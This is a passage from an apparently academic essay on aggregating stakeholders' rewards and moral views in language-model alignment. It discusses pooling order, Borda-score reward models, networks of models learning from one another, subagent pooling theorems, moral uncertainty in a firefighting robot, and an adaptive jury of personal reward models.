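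Pooling by token therefore makes the order matter again. Suppose everyone's reward for "no, never" rises enough to quadruple its odds against every other response. The probability of "no" is then 0.69 if the developer retunes each model before pooling by token, and 0.71 if the developer pools first.

Real training also stops short of the exact optimum. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) derive a version of the equality between summed rewards and multiplied policies, but find that the two approaches perform differently. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and adds the policies' logits. It also subtracts the logits of another policy, trained to imitate responses that fail on any of the rewards. On a benchmark for using software tools, PRISM's responses followed the required format 95.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a model trained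 on the summed rewards. Without the subtracted policy, PRISM still reached 94.9%.

At least part of this gap comes from training speed, since PRISM came close to its best performance after about 3,000 steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000. PRISM's policies also share most of one network and learn from responses that the combined model produces, so they were not tuned separately. The results show that methods with nearly the same theoretical optimum can produce different results after training, but they do not isolate the effect of the order.

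GDPO, one of the methods that Liang and colleagues compare with PRISM, rescales the rewards during training. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and then adds up the results. This is a form of the variance rescaling that philosophers have proposed for moral theories, with the sampled responses as the options. It has the same drawback, since the safety reward may get no more weight on a prompt where safety is at great risk than on one where the risk is trivial.

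### Comparisons in place of rewards

The derivation assumes that developers know each stakeholder's reward, but human feedback mostly consists of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues show that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores, if data is unlimited and the model can assign any score to each response. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

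With Borda scores, the order can matter even if nobody's ranking changes. Suppose 60% of annotators rank response $x$ first, $y$ second and $z$ third, while 40% rank $y$ first, $z$ second and $x$ third. Against a randomly chosen alternative, $y$ wins 70% of the time, $x$ 60% and $z$ 20%, so the reward model scores $y$ highest. Then the developers learn that $z$ contains a factual error and withdraw it. The existing reward model still scores $y$ above $x$, but a new one fitted to comparisons of the two remaining responses would score $x$ higher, because 60% of annotators prefer it to $y$.

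Comparisons also leave out much of the information needed to compute a weighted sum of values. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can prefer one response to another equally often and still differ in their average reward, because some people care more than others. A reward model that scores responses on a limited set of features can also rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator, because it has to fit all the comparisons with the same few parameters and may get a unanimous one wrong to fit the rest. A reward model trained on pooled feedback can therefore violate the Pareto condition before any new evidence arrives.

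### Models that learn from one another

Some systems merge views over many steps rather than all at once. For example, hospitals that cannot share patient data might each train a model on their own feedback and repeatedly adjust it towards the others' models. Vojnović asks whose preferences such a network ends up following.

In each round of Vojnović's model, every agent looks for better responses but is penalized for moving away from a reference model. The reference may be fixed, or it may be a geometric average of the models the agent observes. The agent judges a response by how often its annotators would prefer it to one from a comparison model, which may also be fixed or may come from the other agents' current models. These two choices give four kinds of network.

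Vojnović compares them in an example with three agents and three responses. The central agent's rewards for the responses are 6, 0 and 0.3, and the other two agents each have rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. All three agents start from the same model and have the same temperature. In the long run, the central agent has a quarter of the influence in the network, and each of the others has three eighths.

| | Fixed standard of quality | Standard set by the other agents |
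|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Each agent follows its own rewards | The agents continue to disagree |
| Reference averaged over the agents | All choose the first response | All choose the second response |

In the lower left cell, the size of the rewards counts. The central agent adds 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to the case for the first response, and the others add 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 to the case for the second. In the lower right cell, only the chance of winning a comparison counts, so no preference can count for more than a certain win. The central agent can add at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while the others prefer the second response with probability 0.73 and add 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17. Whether one strong preference outweighs two mild ones therefore depends on a training detail that perhaps nobody considered a moral choice.

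With an averaged reference and a fixed standard, the order of learning and combining does not affect the collective model, which is the geometric average of all the agents' models, weighted by influence. Vojnović shows that after $t$ rounds this average equals its starting value multiplied by $e^{t\bar r(y)}$ and rescaled, where $\bar r(y)$ is the sum of the agents' rewards, each multiplied by the agent's influence and divided by its temperature. A network that alternates between learning and combining therefore reaches the same collective model as one that combines at the start and then tunes the result $t$ times.

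The factor $t$ is a concern, though, because the network applies the same rewards again in every round, as if the annotators had supplied new feedback each time. Even a slight advantage eventually gives one response nearly all the probability. An agent can also increase its weight by multiplying its own rewards, which the other agents cannot see. It gains much less by doing this when the standard comes from comparisons with the other agents.

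Vojnović tested the network with an averaged reference and a fixed standard on three copies of a small language model. Each copy learned to favour a different quality that people had rated. The test used 400 prompts with two responses each. On over half of the prompts, one response had the higher weighted sum of ratings and the other had the higher unweighted sum. After 25 rounds, the collective model favoured the response with the higher weighted sum on 94% of these prompts. The figure was 93% in a second run, where the central model's weight came from the attention it received instead of its low temperature. The formula therefore seems to hold when training is imperfect, at least for a choice between two fixed responses. The experiment did not include the other three kinds of network, or a model trained on merged rewards from the start.

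No published experiment appears to directly test the order of learning and combining moral views in language models. The pooling experiment in *LLM-Prior* is meant to check that two opposed opinions about a coin combine into a more balanced one. A direct test would need several models that represent different people's moral views. Researchers could give each model the same new argument and pool the revised answers, then give that argument to a model that had merged the views beforehand, and compare the results. They would also need to ask the people themselves, since a model tuned to someone's past answers may not revise its answer when that person would.

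### Subagents within one network

A single model may also contain something like several parties. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* treats a network as a pool of subagents, each with its own probabilities for the possible outcomes. A subagent's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A subagent gains from joining a pool if its score is higher when outcomes follow the pool's probabilities than when they follow its own.

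The central theorems are that linear pooling can never make every subagent better off, and that geometric pooling can, but only if there are at least three outcomes. Suppose one subagent gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90, and another gives them 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. The geometric pool gives about 0.041, 0.041 and 0.918. Each subagent's score rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the pool moves probability from the outcomes they dispute to the one they both favour. The linear pool gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and both scores fall to −0.417. With only two outcomes, the pool lies between the two subagents' probabilities, so at least one subagent's score falls.

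These theorems favour the same rule as the results on the order of updating, though they are not about order themselves. They also fit how language models work, since adding logits inside a network pools the components' probabilities geometrically. How far they bear on moral views depends on whether a subagent's predictions can stand for what is good for it. That assumption is reasonable for a network trained to predict text, but a stakeholder can expect an injustice without wanting it. The theorems also allow a subagent to benefit from a pool while one of its own parts does worse.

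### Adjusting the merged weights in use

An AI can also keep its merged weights and adjust them to each situation, as Szabo and Modgil's firefighting robot does. They show that this can violate the Pareto condition even if the AI maximises expected choiceworthiness. In their example, the robot has credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences elsewhere. Both theories rank saving the insulin above saving the patient.

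Because its forecasts are unreliable, the robot again multiplies by 0.1 the credence behind every judgement that relies on a forecast. Under both theories, judgements about the insulin room rely on forecasts, so rescaling returns the credences there to 0.6 and 0.4. Under two-level utilitarianism, the robot can judge the patient's room by a rule about saving lives, so only act utilitarianism loses credence there.

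| | Credence for the insulin room | Value of saving the insulin | Credence for the patient's room | Value of saving the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, contrary to both theories. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under any rule for combining theories that responds enough to credences, if the context can freely change the credences for each act. They compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not regard it as a defect. Individual departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher proportion of women than of men, but the university as a whole admitted a higher proportion of men, because more women applied to departments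 that were hard to get into.

The comparison may count against the robot. The overall Berkeley figures mislead about how departments treated women because they mix men's and women's applications in different proportions. The robot's totals likewise mix the two theories in different proportions for the two rooms. The totals also depend on where the zero is placed on each theory's scale, which should make no difference to a choice between two acts. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values, they become 1 and 0. The difference between the rooms is the same under that theory, but the totals are now 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the robot saves the insulin.

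The robot would avoid both problems by updating each theory's valuations in light of the poor forecast before the merger. It would recalculate the value of saving the insulin under each theory, allowing for the chance that the blockade will soon end, and then use weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for both rooms. It might still save the patient, but only if at least one theory came to recommend doing so.

### A jury that changes as values change

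The *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* pipeline (Freedman 2026) keeps people's views separate until it chooses a response. It first learns a small set of basic reward functions from many people's comparisons. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions. When a user asks a question, a language model proposes several responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule selects the winner. As society's values change, the developers ask new people a short list of questions, fit only their weights, and add their reward models to the jury pool.

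This is a form of update-then-aggregate at the level of a society, since new jurors' views reflect what has happened since the last survey. It also takes far fewer resources than retraining, because the basic reward functions stay the same. But an individual juror's model does not learn. It keeps producing the votes that person would have cast when surveyed, until the developers remove it.

Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-chosen weights on six moral concerns such as equality, loyalty and purity. The fitted reward models ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs as the simulated people would have. Juries from different centuries mostly chose different responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases,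 but with a mixed jury they agreed in only one of three. The choice of voting rule therefore matters more when a jury spans a period of moral change. Because the weights were assumed, the experiment shows how the method behaves, not how real values have changed.

The developers also have to decide how long jurors should serve. Suppose the distribution of values in the population moves by at most $\delta$ between surveys, and the jury includes everyone from the last $\omega$ surveys. Freedman proves that old views then add at most

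$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. With $\delta = 0.02$ and five surveys, that is 0.04. Dismissing jurors sooner reduces this error, but it leaves a smaller jury, which is more likely to be unrepresentative by chance. Errors in fitting each juror's weights add a further amount.

The bound measures only differences in values that the basic reward functions can express. If the people in the original survey never disagreed about fish, those functions may not distinguish someone who cares about fish from someone who does not. New jurors who had since learned that fish can suffer would then vote much as the old ones did, and the developers would have to learn new reward functions to reflect the change.
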